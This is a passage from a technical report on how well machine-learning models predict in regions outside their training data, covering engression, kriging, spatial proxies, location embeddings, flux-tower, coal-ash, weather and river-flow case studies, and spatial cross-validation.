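A coarse climate grid could produce this kind of noise, because trees respond to the temperature at their plot, which differs from the average of its grid cell. Suppose the true x at each site is within 3 of the recorded x. Sites recorded as x = 5 then have true values between 2 and 8, so their responses contain information about g at 8. The highest of these responses are close to 16 if y keeps rising, but cluster at 12 if it levels off.

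A model of the average response at each x discards information about how responses vary around that average. Engression fits the whole distribution of responses. For each training point, the network uses random noise to simulate responses, and training minimises the average distance between measured and simulated responses, minus half the average distance between two simulated responses. Without the subtracted term, the simulated responses would all collapse onto the median.

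This works only if g always rises or always falls, at least near the edge of the data. The highest responses at a given x then come from the highest noise values (or, if g falls, from the lowest), and the method can assign each response to a true x. A flat plateau breaks this condition, but a curve that rises slowly towards 12 does not. Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression recovers g beyond the edge of the data by up to the largest noise value. In the example, with noise of up to 1, it would recover g only up to x = 6, where the two continuations diverge.

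If the noise is measurement error in the response, sites at x = 5 scatter around 10 whatever the curve does at 8, so they give the method no information about the curve there. Shen and Meinshausen analyzed a simple case of this kind, with a quadratic relation and only two distinct values of x, and engression produced a straight line. The scatter partly tests the assumption that the noise is inside g, since such noise spreads the responses most where the curve is steep. Where the curve is straight, the two kinds of noise look alike.

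Shen and Meinshausen compared engression with other methods on real data, using 30 pairs of variables from climate science, ecology, public health and other fields. In 590 set-ups, they trained on one end of a predictor's range and tested on the other, then counted how often each method's squared error was more than 30 percent above that of the best method. This happened in 12 to 14 percent of set-ups for engression, depending on how they chose its settings, against 34 percent for linear regression, 41 to 60 percent for ordinary networks trained on squared error and 62 percent for a type of random forest. The success of linear regression suggests that many of these relations were close to linear. None of the splits was geographical, however, and nobody seems to have published a test of engression from one region to another. Engression assumes that the relation between the variables stays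 the same, so it does not protect against a conditional shift.

### Kriging returns to the mean

Kriging applies the local correction described earlier to the measured values themselves. With one neighbour, it moves the prediction from a known average towards the neighbour's value, by a fraction equal to the correlation between the two places. The uncertainty that remains is the kriging variance, sill × (1 − correlation²). With the variogram from Smith's course notes, a mean of 20 and a neighbour's value of 24, this gives:

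| Distance to the neighbour | Prediction | Kriging variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| 6 or more | 20.0 | 4.0 |

The growing variance is a useful warning that random forests and ordinary neural networks don't provide by default. But it stops growing at the variogram's range, so a place seven units from the data and a place seven thousand units away get the same prediction and the same variance. The formula uses only distances and the variogram, so it can't show whether a distant region differs from the training region. The figure of 4.0 is right there only if the two regions have the same mean and variability.

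A Gaussian process uses the same mathematics, and machine-learning researchers often apply it in predictor space. In the opening example, the training responses average 5. If correlation in x falls to zero over 3 units, the training point at x = 5 has no influence at x = 8, so the prediction there is the average, 5, which is half the value at the edge of the data.

Most users avoid this by replacing the constant mean with a fitted trend, such as a line, which brings the prediction back to 16. The variance then also includes the uncertainty of the slope and keeps growing with distance from the data. For a line fitted to eleven evenly spaced points from 0 to 5 with independent noise, the variance of a new observation is 1.09 times the noise variance in the middle of the data, 1.32 times at x = 5 and 2.19 times at x = 8. These figures are valid only if the line continues, and the formula still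 gives 2.19 at x = 8 if y levels off at 12.

Regression kriging fits a trend on the predictors, then adds a correction by kriging the trend's errors at the training points (the residuals). Beyond the range, the distance over which the residuals are correlated, the correction vanishes and the method extrapolates as its trend does. If the trend is a random forest, predictions again stay constant as the predictors move beyond their training values.

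### Coordinates as predictors

An ordinary random forest makes no use of location. Many mapmakers try to give it the benefits of kriging by adding predictors that describe position, which *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling* (Milà, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) calls *spatial proxies*. The simplest are the coordinates. Others are the distances to the corners and centre of the study area, or to every training point, which adds one predictor per measurement.

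Proxies such as coordinates can stand in for drivers that nobody has mapped. If soil quality improves from west to east across a region and no soil map exists, a random forest can split on the east–west coordinate and learn most of the soil effect. In a new region further east, every field has a coordinate above the last threshold, so the forest treats them all like fields on the eastern edge of the training region, regardless of their distance or soil.

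Milà and colleagues simulated maps on a grid of 300 by 100 cells. They drew 200 training points from one part of the grid, sometimes evenly or randomly spread and sometimes in clusters, and compared forests with and without proxies, fitting 12,800 models in all. In the separate part of the grid with no training points, forests without proxies predicted better in every setting. Within the sampled part, proxies reduced the error when the training points were well spread and the ordinary predictors left strongly autocorrelated residuals. With clustered points, proxies usually made predictions worse, because much of the sampled part was far from any cluster. Using the distances to every training point as proxies gave some of the largest gains where proxies helped, but tended to do worse than plain coordinates where they did not.

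Real data from Spain followed the same pattern. The country's 195 weather stations are well spread, and a random forest with only elevation and proxies mapped annual temperature almost as well as one with a full set of predictors. The 124 stations that measure fine particles are clustered. Adding proxies to a fine-particle model that had only road density greatly improved its score in random cross-validation. But when the researchers chose the folds to match the distances at which the map would have to predict, the model had almost no skill with or without proxies.

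Location is better modeled through the errors than included as a predictor. *RF–GLS*, a random forest that accounts for correlated errors while growing its trees and then kriges the residuals, matched or beat the best ordinary forest in every setting that Milà and colleagues simulated. Its largest gains came within the sampled area, where the residuals carry information. In a new area, its main advantage is that its trees don't use coordinates.

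### Embeddings in place of coordinates

Another way to use coordinates is a *location encoder*, a pretrained network that turns latitude and longitude into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the place. *SatCLIP* (Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) trained one on 100,000 satellite images spread almost evenly over the world's land. One network summarised each image as 256 numbers, and a second produced 256 numbers from the image's coordinates alone. Training made the two lists similar for the same place and dissimilar for different places. After training, the coordinate network works without images. Two distant places that look alike from above should get similar embeddings, so California and central Chile can have similar predictor values even though they are far apart.

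Location encoders learn from different kinds of data. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) describes several, including SINR, which learns from species occurrence records, and Climplicit, which learns from climate data. GeoCLIP learns from photographs posted on Flickr.

In *A multi-view contrastive learning framework for spatial embeddings in risk modelling*, Holvoet, Blier-Wong and Antonio (2026) examined how predictions of French house prices change when embeddings replace coordinates. They had 200,000 sales from 2017 to 2023, but none from Bas-Rhin, Haut-Rhin and Moselle, departments that do not report to the national database. They trained boosted trees on each property's features and location, then calculated the average predicted price if all the properties were in a given postal code, which isolates the effect of location.

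With latitude and longitude as inputs, the location effect in the three departments missing from the sales data was a few flat blocks, each copied from the nearest area with sales. The researchers then replaced the coordinates with embeddings from an encoder they had trained on satellite images and on counts of shops, schools and similar places at 95,857 European locations. The model now predicted lower prices in the rural middle of the area and higher prices along the German border, where Strasbourg lies.

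That pattern is plausible, but the study could not check the predicted prices because the database has no prices for these departments. The encoder's training data also included images and map data from there, but no prices. The embeddings reduced the boosted trees' squared error by about 7 percent on a random fifth of the sales, held out for testing. Those test sales had training sales around them, so this gain does not measure accuracy in a region without training sales.

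*A Proxy Consistency Loss for Grounded Fusion* (2026) tests air quality predictions on a checkerboard of training and test areas with 8-degree spacing, roughly 900 kilometres from north to south. Every method was less accurate than under a random split. Adding a pretrained encoder reduced this drop, and GeoCLIP helped more than Climplicit. An encoder trained from scratch on the task helped only with an added training term. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) uses boosted trees to predict 27 health, social and environmental variables in areas without labels. Embeddings of population behaviour gave an average R² of 0.70 and outperformed SatCLIP, GeoCLIP and simple distance-weighted interpolation on 25 of the 27 variables.

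An encoder's own training data may cover only some regions. GeoCLIP's photographs come mostly from North America and Europe, and the released version of *CartoVec* (2026), an encoder trained on open map data, covers only the north-east of the United States. Outside such areas the embedding is itself an extrapolation, and the output of a model that uses it does not show this. An encoder's performance also depends on the task. In Klemmer and colleagues' comparison, GeoCLIP had the highest R² for median income, 0.50, against −0.84 for raw coordinates. For air temperature, raw coordinates reached 0.82 and GeoCLIP −3.11, far worse than predicting the average everywhere.

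Embeddings also do not always describe spatial effects better than coordinates do. In *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, Kiv (2026) simulated data in which the effects of the predictors varied from place to place in a known way, and measured how well models built on eleven encoders recovered those effects. Models that used plain latitude and longitude remained competitive whether the data covered a small grid, counties or the whole globe.

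## How much accuracy do models lose in new regions?

Models trained in some regions and tested in others lose anywhere from a little of their predictive skill to all of it. The scores are hard to compare because studies differ in the variable they predict, how they measure error and what they count as a new region. This section starts with flux towers because Fries and colleagues ran the same models through three increasingly difficult tests on one network of towers.

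### Three tests on 207 flux towers

The FLUXtrapolation benchmark contains hourly measurements from 207 towers between 2015 and 2022. The 13 predictors include air temperature, sunlight, the dryness of the air, vegetation type and satellite measures of greenness and moisture. Separate models predict evapotranspiration, photosynthesis and the net carbon balance, which is the difference between the carbon an ecosystem takes up through photosynthesis and the carbon it releases through respiration.

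In the easiest test, the models train on data up to 2018 and predict later years at the same towers. A harder test removes 40 randomly chosen towers from the training data, and the hardest removes the 40 warmest.

Fries and colleagues measure covariate shift by training a classifier to distinguish training hours from test hours using their predictor values, much as Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence between two regions. The classifier's score is the average of its success rates on training hours and on test hours, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. The ranking given earlier, with the least covariate shift in the later years and the most at the warmest towers, is based on these scores.

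Conditional shift takes more work to measure, because a model's error also changes when the conditions change. Errors in evapotranspiration are larger on a hot afternoon than at night, so a test set with more hot afternoons has a higher error even if the relation is the same. The researchers remove this effect with a classifier of the same kind. For each test hour, it estimates the probability s that an hour with these predictor values comes from the test set. The hour then gets the weight

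w = (1 − s) / s

A test hour with s = 0.2 resembles the training data and gets a weight of 4, while one with s = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25. Hours with s of 0.9 or more get no weight because the training data have almost nothing like them. This weighting makes the test hours resemble the training hours, the reverse of the importance weighting described earlier, which produced weights that were too large and unstable. If the relation between predictors and outcome is the same in both sets, the weighted test error should match the error on training-set hours that the model has not seen. A higher weighted test error is a sign of conditional shift.

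| | Later years, same towers | 40 random new towers | 40 warmest towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evapotranspiration** | | | |
| Median hourly error, best method | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Median hourly error, constant prediction | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Excess error under familiar conditions | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| **Photosynthesis** | | | |
| Median hourly error, best method | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Median hourly error, constant prediction | 6.2 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
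| Excess error under familiar conditions | 14% | 17% | 2% |

The errors are RMSEs, in hundredths of a millimetre of water per hour for evapotranspiration and in micromoles of carbon dioxide per square metre per second for photosynthesis. For evapotranspiration, the typical error is 21 percent higher at random new towers than in later years at the old ones, and 44 percent higher at the warmest towers. Some of that rise isn't due to the models, because a constant prediction also does worse at the warmest towers. The best method's error is 42 percent of the constant prediction's error in the later years, 49 percent at random new towers and 51 percent at the warmest ones. Relative to the constant prediction, most of the loss comes from moving to a new tower, and the extra warmth adds little.

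For photosynthesis, the error is slightly lower at the warmest towers than at random new ones, but it rises from 46 to 56 percent of the error of a constant prediction. The excess error under familiar conditions is only 2 percent at the warmest towers, so the loss more likely comes from conditions missing from the training data. For evapotranspiration at the same towers, the relation itself seems to have shifted. These percentages are rough, and a second version of the calculation, which scores both sets on the conditions they share, gives 8 percent for photosynthesis at the warmest towers. Fries and colleagues also warn that RMSE does not account for some sites being noisier than others, so part of the excess may be noise. The 14 percent in later years is still informative because the towers were the same.

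The median also understates the error at the worst towers. Even with the best method for each test, the hourly error for evapotranspiration for one tower in ten exceeds 6.4 in the later years, 7.3 at random new towers and 8.4 at the warmest ones. That last figure is more than twice the typical error at a familiar tower.

The methods also differ most at these bad towers. At the warmest towers, the gap between the best method and the fourth best is about 16 percent at the median and 19 percent at the 90th percentile. The gap is far wider with weekly averages, where the 90th-percentile error is 4.0 for an ordinary neural network and 7.3 for Group DRO, a method that concentrates on the training sites with the largest errors. Predicting a constant gives an error of 6.6, which is lower than Group DRO's.

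Fries and colleagues tried two other methods built for distribution shift, CORAL and MMD, which push a network to represent different training sites alike. They scored every method by how much it reduced the error of a linear regression, averaged over the three tests and all time scales. On the 90th-percentile errors for evapotranspiration, CORAL scored 0.17, the same as the ordinary network and about the same as boosted trees at 0.16. MMD scored −0.25, worse than the linear regression. Its median hourly error in the later years was 9.3, the same as the constant prediction's, which suggests a failed training run rather than a flaw in the method. On median errors for photosynthesis and the net carbon balance, MMD beat the ordinary network by 0.01. None of these methods clearly improved on ordinary training, though each got only five trial settings for its extra parameters, and more tuning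 might change the order.

No method was much better than a constant prediction at telling an unusual year from a normal one. The researchers compared each year's average at a random new tower with that tower's long-term mean. At the 90th percentile, the errors ranged from 0.84 to 0.94, against 0.92 for the constant. A model can thus predict an ecosystem's daily and seasonal cycles in a new place and still be nearly useless for predicting its good and bad years, which matter a great deal to climate scientists.

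### Four coal-ash sites

Coal-fired power stations store ash in ponds and landfills, and metals leach from these into the groundwater. Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan (2026), in *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard*, tried to use satellite and environmental data to map this contamination around four power stations in Virginia. For each monitoring well, they divided each metal's concentration by a reference threshold and added up the results, then used kriging to estimate the values between wells. They labelled the quarter of each site with the lowest values "lower hazard" and the rest "higher hazard", and trained a random forest with 65 predictors to tell the two apart.

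The accuracy scores can mislead because three quarters of the land is labeled "higher hazard". A program that gives that answer everywhere is right about 75 percent of the time.

| Site | Model tested on unseen blocks of the same site | Always "higher" | Model trained on the other three sites | Always "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glen Lyn | 92.4% | 74.3% | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| Bremo | 76.8% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
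| Chesterfield | 82.8% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
| Possum Point | 88.8% | 75.3% | 74.5% | 75.4% |

The two baselines differ slightly because the test pixels differ. The random forest was useful at Glen Lyn and Possum Point when it had training data from the same site, but it had no skill in the leave-one-site-out tests. Each of those tests contained more than 12,000 lower-hazard pixels, of which it correctly classified between 5 and 332. Karim and colleagues tried five other algorithms, and none did much better.

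Their explanation starts with the most important predictors, which were soil texture variables at Glen Lyn and surface temperature at Bremo and Chesterfield. The soil maps have a resolution of 250 metres, the temperature data one kilometre and the humidity data about 12 kilometres, so their values change smoothly across a site, as does the kriged hazard map. A random forest can therefore use clay content or surface temperature like coordinates to learn which side of the site is cleaner, but the same clay content does not indicate the same hazard at another power station.

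The labels add to the problem because they are relative to each site. "Lower hazard" means the lowest quarter of a particular site, and the highest value on the hazard map is 13.8 at Possum Point but 59.2 at Chesterfield. The same groundwater could be in the upper class at one site and the lower class at another. So the relation between predictors and response could not have been the same across the sites, even if the plants had reacted to metals identically everywhere.

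Near the wells, higher metal concentrations went with lower vegetation indices in 24 of 33 combinations of metal and site. This physical signal was weak, and a model with only vegetation predictors did no better than guessing at Bremo and hardly better at Chesterfield. The random forest relied on stronger patterns that held only locally.

### Poverty maps and species maps

Errors in a new region can also be systematic. In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in East Africa. In areas without surveys, models overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single economic sector, and tended to underestimate it in wealthier, urban and more diversified economies. Methods that take account of location improved overall accuracy but did little for areas where predictions were already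 inaccurate.

Weak predictors alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that satellite data explain 60 percent of the variance in welfare, and that all values follow a normal distribution. A well-fitted model then gives places with true welfare y an average prediction of

mean + 0.6 × (y − mean)

Districts 10 points below the mean get predictions only 6 points below it, on average, so they look 4 points richer than they are. Districts 10 points above the mean look 4 points poorer. These errors also occur inside the surveyed area, but there they offset each other in the overall average. In a region where nearly every district is poor, they make the whole region look richer than it is. An aid agency that uses the map to decide where to spend money would then miss some of the poor people it is trying to reach.

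Ru and colleagues conclude that poverty mapping needs training data that better represent poor and rural places, and more informative satellite measures of them. In this report's terms, they suspect problems with both coverage and drivers. The underestimates in rich areas suggest a problem with the drivers, because a lack of poor places in the surveys alone would push all the predictions up.

For plants and animals, part of the information that models lack is which other species are present. Basile, Pichler and colleagues, in *Harnessing the power of machine and deep learning*, trained models on 134,689 records of 1,776 species from 2,387 European forest plots. The species included beetles, birds, mosses and their relatives, fungi, lichens and plants, and the predictors were more than 100 satellite variables and 98 climate variables. Some of the models were *joint* models, which predict many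 species together and can learn which ones tend to share a site. The researchers then applied the continental models to regions with a different mix of species and checked the predictions against separate records.

Deep neural networks were the best method at the continental scale, but they were less accurate, and not dependable, when transferred to the regions. It is hard to say how much accuracy they lost because the two scales used different scores. The continental score, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks an occupied plot above an unoccupied one. The regional score, the Boyce index, uses only places where the species was found and measures whether they are concentrated where the model predicts good habitat. It runs from −1 to 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

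The regional predictions were better for birds, mosses and plants, which the continental data represented better. Basile and colleagues suggest that differences in species composition between regions may matter more than ecologists have assumed. A beetle may be absent from a suitable forest because of a competitor or a missing host tree, and 200 climate and satellite variables may not capture either. If so, the relation between environment and occurrence changes between regions, and better coverage of the climate would not correct for that change.

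### Weather models on a mirrored Earth

In weather forecasting, the relation between inputs and outputs should be the same everywhere, because the laws of physics are. Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) used this to test models in *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*. They swapped north and south in all the input data, including the land and sea surface, and adjusted everything else to keep the physics consistent. The correct forecast for this mirrored Earth is the mirror image of the ordinary forecast, apart from rounding errors. A second test swapped east and west, and a third rotated the globe by 180 degrees of longitude.

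Höver and colleagues tried machine-learning models, which failed with physically impossible results. Hybrid models, which combine a conventional simulation of the atmosphere with learned components, also failed. The researchers infer that the models have probably learned statistical patterns tied to particular places and not the underlying physics.

This failure may not harm tomorrow's forecast, since real forecasts don't involve a mirrored planet. It matters in a changing climate, where familiar places develop unfamiliar conditions. The research project web page *Machine learning in atmospheric models with generalization in space and time* gives the example of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which may have memorized that the tropics are warmer than the middle latitudes. The page contrasts it with NeuralGCM, a hybrid that corrects one column of air at a time without information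 about where the column is. Such a model could apply what it learns from winter in Spain to summer in Britain. The argument is sensible, but hybrid models failed in Höver's tests, so a hybrid design doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize.

The way a network represents position can cause large errors by itself. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports an experiment in which three versions of a model were trained on a *cubed sphere*, a grid made by projecting the six faces of a cube onto the globe, and then run on the same grid rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation moved the grid cells but left the weather unchanged. The version with a standard position encoding raised tropical rainfall by 75 percent, and its error in water vapour nearly tripled. The two versions with an encoding that respects the geometry of the sphere kept tropical rain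 within 10 percent, although their water-vapour error still grew by about half. All three had performed almost equally well on the original grid, so ordinary testing would not have distinguished them. The comparison covers a single three-hour forecast from one date, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to measure its usual size.

Weather models can still learn things that apply elsewhere. When they forecast an extreme event that is new to a region, they seem to draw on comparable or stronger events in other parts of the world, but there is little sign that they can extrapolate from weaker ones. Sun et al., in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, call this transfer between regions encouraging, and also surprising because the inputs implicitly contain regional information. They still conclude that the rarest cyclones need new ways of training.

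### Rivers without gauges

River flow is the best-known case of successful prediction in new regions. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have a gauge that records flow. Hydrologists devoted a research decade, from 2003 to 2012, to prediction in ungauged basins, but had made little progress by its end. The usual models needed years of local flow data to set their parameters.

In *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, Kratzert and co-authors trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) using data from 531 basins in the United States with about 30 years of daily records. These networks read a sequence of daily weather and carry an internal state from day to day, which can represent the snow and soil water stored in a basin. The researchers split the basins into groups and predicted each group with a network trained on the others.

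Hydrologists score such predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. It uses the formula given earlier for R², applied to one basin's flow over time. A score of 0 equals predicting the basin's own average flow every day, which is already more than anyone knows about a basin without a gauge. Upstream Tech (2019) gives the comparison in its announcement of the paper:

| Model | Flow data from the basin itself | Median efficiency |
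|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 0.69 |
| Sacramento model, a standard conventional model | 15 years | 0.64 |
| US National Water Model | – | 0.58 |

An LSTM with no training data from the river outperformed the Sacramento model, a standard model fitted to that river. This comparison does not show how much accuracy the LSTM lost by lacking local data, and a weak conventional model would make the LSTM look better than it is. But the Sacramento model is a fair benchmark, and someone who needs a forecast for an ungauged river cares mostly about which approach is better.

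Google has since built a global flood model on the same principle, using data from 5,680 gauges. Its developers tested it at each gauge after training it without that gauge's data, and they used different years for training and testing. The model's forecasts of extreme flows up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of GloFAS, the flood system of the European Union's Copernicus programme, and sometimes more so. GloFAS had an advantage in this comparison because its operators had calibrated it on some of the same gauges.

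Reliability varied a great deal between continents. For floods of a size that occurs about once in five years, the developers scored the models from 0 to 1, combining the share of alarms that were correct with the share of floods caught. Google's model scored 0.46 in the south-west Pacific and 0.21 in South America. GloFAS also did worst in South America, at 0.15, so the continent is difficult for more than one kind of model.

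Razavi, Li and colleagues (2025) allege in *Importance of scientific rigour in validating machine learning models* that the validation of Google's model has multiple critical flaws, which substantially inflate the model's apparent skill and make it unreliable for real warnings. Their conference abstract does not list the flaws, so the claim is hard to assess. The design does have one clear limitation, because Google's main scores come from randomly chosen test gauges, which often have other gauges nearby, on the same river or in the next valley. The developers also ran tests that left out entire continents, climate zones and connected river systems, but the headline figures don't come from those tests.

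Predicting river flow in a country with no gauges is harder than predicting it at one ungauged site in a well-measured country. *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves* (2020) deals with the harder case. It adds flow duration curves, which give the share of days on which a river exceeds each level of flow, and combines networks with different inputs.

*UniGIO* (2026), a model that generates weather records for stations, had an average temperature error of 1.88 degrees on stations withheld at random from around the world. It was less accurate in Africa and South America when trained without any stations from those continents. The drop was larger in South America, though the model still had useful skill there. A tenth of the local stations was enough to improve accuracy markedly.

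More recent work shows that the choice of network still matters. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues, 2026) compared an LSTM with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for predicting upstream flow. The LSTM did better, and information about flow further downstream substantially improved both, another example of the benefit of nearby measurements. However, the target was simulated flow from the National Water Model, which follows the model's equations more closely than flow in a real river does.

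### Why river models do better

The river models had a great advantage over those for the coal-ash sites because most of the water in a river fell as rain or snow, and weather data exist for every basin on Earth. Many LSTMs for rivers also receive fixed descriptions of each basin, such as its soil, slope and geology, which should let the network treat a sandy basin differently from a rocky one. *Exploring the Limits of Spatial Generalization Ability* (Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, 2025) compared networks trained with and without these descriptions. The difference in accuracy was negligible, especially in basins that the networks had not seen.

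Heudorfer and colleagues conclude that such networks cannot use the physical properties of a basin to adapt to a new place. The LSTM's success therefore seems to come from applying a general response to the local weather, one that suits most basins fairly well. It would probably do badly where geology affects streamflow more than weather does, for example where most of the rain sinks into limestone and comes up in another valley. Heudorfer and colleagues suspect that the basin descriptions are poor or that the networks receive them in an unhelpful form, so better maps of soil and rock might still help.

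Testing models in later years at the towers they were trained on shows how closely the predictors determine the response. In that test, the lowest weekly error was 28 percent of the constant prediction's error for photosynthesis, 32 percent for evapotranspiration and 42 percent for the net carbon balance. This fits the view of Fries and colleagues that the net balance depends more on factors nobody maps. At the warmest towers, the three figures rise to 39, 47 and about 50 percent. The net balance is still the hardest to predict there, but it lost the least accuracy because its predictions were already the weakest at the familiar towers. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model transfers well if it was weak where it was trained.

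At the other end of the scale, the inputs determine the response almost completely. Lawenda, Krasicka and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations*, trained networks on 10,584 simulated fires in Rectoret, a wooded area in Catalonia. Given the current fire, terrain, vegetation and wind, a network predicts which cells will be on fire 30 minutes later. They then used the networks without retraining in La Pedriza, a granite massif near Madrid. The maps there are five times coarser, so each input image covers 25 times as much ground.

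The comparison included three of the four networks, and all three lost a small but systematic amount of accuracy. The conditions were close to ideal for transfer. Simulated fires obey fixed equations, the fuel map comes from the same classification that the simulator uses, and the networks relied mostly on the distance to the edge of the fire, which means the same thing in Madrid as in Catalonia. The result is good evidence that a change of landscape need not reduce accuracy much when the relation between the inputs and the fire's spread stays fixed. Real fires also depend on gusts, dry grass that no map records and the work of firefighters, so the result is only weak evidence about them.

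The river models' other advantage is the number and variety of their training sites. Kratzert's basins ranged from 4 to 2,000 square kilometres and from very wet to very dry, and included 12 of the 13 types of plant cover in a common classification. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019), which used the same American data set, found that adding basins improved accuracy even when the training set already had hundreds, and that longer records also helped.

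Each leave-one-site-out test in the coal-ash study used 60,000 training pixels, but they came from only three power stations. The training data therefore included only three examples of whatever differs between stations, such as geology, climate or the age of the ash ponds, and a random forest with 65 predictors can fit three examples in many ways. For predictions at a fourth station, the effective sample size was closer to three than to 60,000.

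## Why can a high test score say little about a new region?

Researchers found the losses described so far because they held out whole towers, power stations or continents. Many mapmakers instead hold out randomly chosen points and publish the resulting score with the map. When the data are clustered, this score mostly measures how well the model predicts places very close to its training data.

### Eight plots along a road

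Suppose someone wants to map biomass along a forest road 400 kilometres long. Field crews have measured eight plots, four near each of two villages:

| Position (km) | 100 | 101 | 102 | 103 | 300 | 301 | 302 | 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass (tonnes per hectare) | 250 | 254 | 248 | 252 | 350 | 346 | 352 | 348 |

A crude model could ignore climate, soil and satellite images and predict, for any place on the road, the average of the plots in the nearest group. If we test it by holding out one plot at a time, the other three plots in the group give a prediction that is never more than 4 tonnes off, and R² is 0.996. If we hold out a whole group at a time, the model can only average the plots at the other village. Its errors then all lie between 95 and 101 tonnes, and R² falls to −3.0, far worse than predicting the overall mean for every plot.

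The two tests differ in the distance from a test plot to the nearest training plot, and neither distance matches the one that the map has to bridge in use:

| Situation | Average distance to the nearest training plot |
|---|---|
| One plot held out | 1 km |
| Map in use, any place on the road | 48.5 km |
| Whole group held out | 198.5 km |

Only 46 of the 400 kilometres lie within 10 kilometres of a plot, so the first test gives almost no information about the rest of the road.

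The mismatch arises because the plots are clustered. If the crews had picked eight spots at random along the road, a held-out plot would on average be 28 kilometres from the nearest other plot, and a random place on the road would on average be 24 kilometres from the nearest plot. Holding out random plots would then be a fair test, if anything slightly too hard.

### Predictors that reveal location

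A random forest can exploit nearby plots in the same way through its predictors, as the coal-ash model did with clay content. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) gives another example, a lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations because of that history, and they also have similar climates. A model that predicts lizards from climate will therefore find a relation even if climate has no effect on them. It will do well on held-out islands among the training islands but could fail completely elsewhere.

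Ploton and colleagues trained a random forest on 500 pixels in central Africa to predict latitude and longitude from the 36 predictors they used for biomass. Its typical error was about 25 kilometres, which is well within the range of spatial autocorrelation for biomass. A model that can locate a pixel this precisely can therefore predict its biomass from nearby training pixels, even if climate and reflected light are unrelated to biomass.

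Statisticians usually check a model's residuals for spatial autocorrelation, which suggests that the model lacks a spatially structured driver. This check does not catch the problem. In Ploton's random cross-validation, the residuals showed no autocorrelation because the random forest had already absorbed the spatial pattern into its predictions. Roberts and colleagues add that randomly chosen test data also distort model selection. Testing on points close to the training data favours models that are too complex, because extra complexity helps to reproduce local patterns.

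### Holding out blocks and buffers

The common remedy is to put some distance between test points and training points. *Block cross-validation* divides the study area into squares, or uses an algorithm to group the points into clusters, and holds out one square or cluster at a time.

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) note in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* that points near the edge of a block still have training points just across the line. In a square block with sides of 150 kilometres, the average distance from a point to the edge is only 25 kilometres. *Buffered cross-validation* guarantees a minimum distance between the test point and the training data. It holds out a single point, deletes every training point within a chosen radius, fits the model to the rest and predicts the held-out point. This is slow because it takes one model fit per test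 point. Drawing a buffer around each block combines the two methods.

Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, use a forestry example to explain why a buffer is needed between training and test data. The driver of a heavy harvester has to choose a route over ground that will carry the machine, using soil types predicted for places well ahead. If the model's error is estimated from test points a few metres from the training data, the estimate is too optimistic for that purpose, and the harvester may sink. In three Finnish cases, two on how fast water drains through soil and one on harvester damage, ordinary cross-validation gave estimates up to 40 percent more optimistic than the buffered version.

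Buffering also shrinks the training set, which could by itself make a model worse. Pohjankukka and colleagues checked this by deleting the same number of training points at random, which lowered accuracy only negligibly compared with deleting the points nearest the test data.

### The biomass model at a distance

Ploton's group applied both methods to the central African data. For the block version, they grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, none more than 150 kilometres across, and predicted each cluster from the others.

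| Test | R² | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

In the spatial test, the 36 predictors reduced the squared error by only about 11 percent compared with a constant prediction.

For the buffered version, they drew 1,000 test pixels and repeated each prediction with 16 buffers, from 0 to 150 kilometres. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was some 50 kilometres away, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometres. They then trained a second random forest on only the pixels' coordinates. Its accuracy was very similar and declined with distance in much the same way. They concluded that the satellite and environmental predictors had little or no predictive power for biomass at this scale, and that the model's accuracy near the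 plots came from proximity to them.

The study's most convincing result is that a model given only coordinates did as well as the full model, which should not have happened if the environmental information mattered. A low score in a spatial test is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the test was too hard. Ploton's group limits the claim to its own inputs, which included ten-year averages of reflected light. Measures of how the light changes over the year might do better.

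The study began with two well-known maps of tropical biomass that had good validation statistics but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Both relied on a satellite laser that measured spots 170 metres apart along its track, with tens of kilometres between tracks. A randomly held-out spot therefore has measured neighbours nearby on its own track, while most of the forest between tracks has none. Ploton and colleagues suspect that this inflated the scores of both maps, but they could not check because the mapmakers had not released the training data.

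### How large should a block be?

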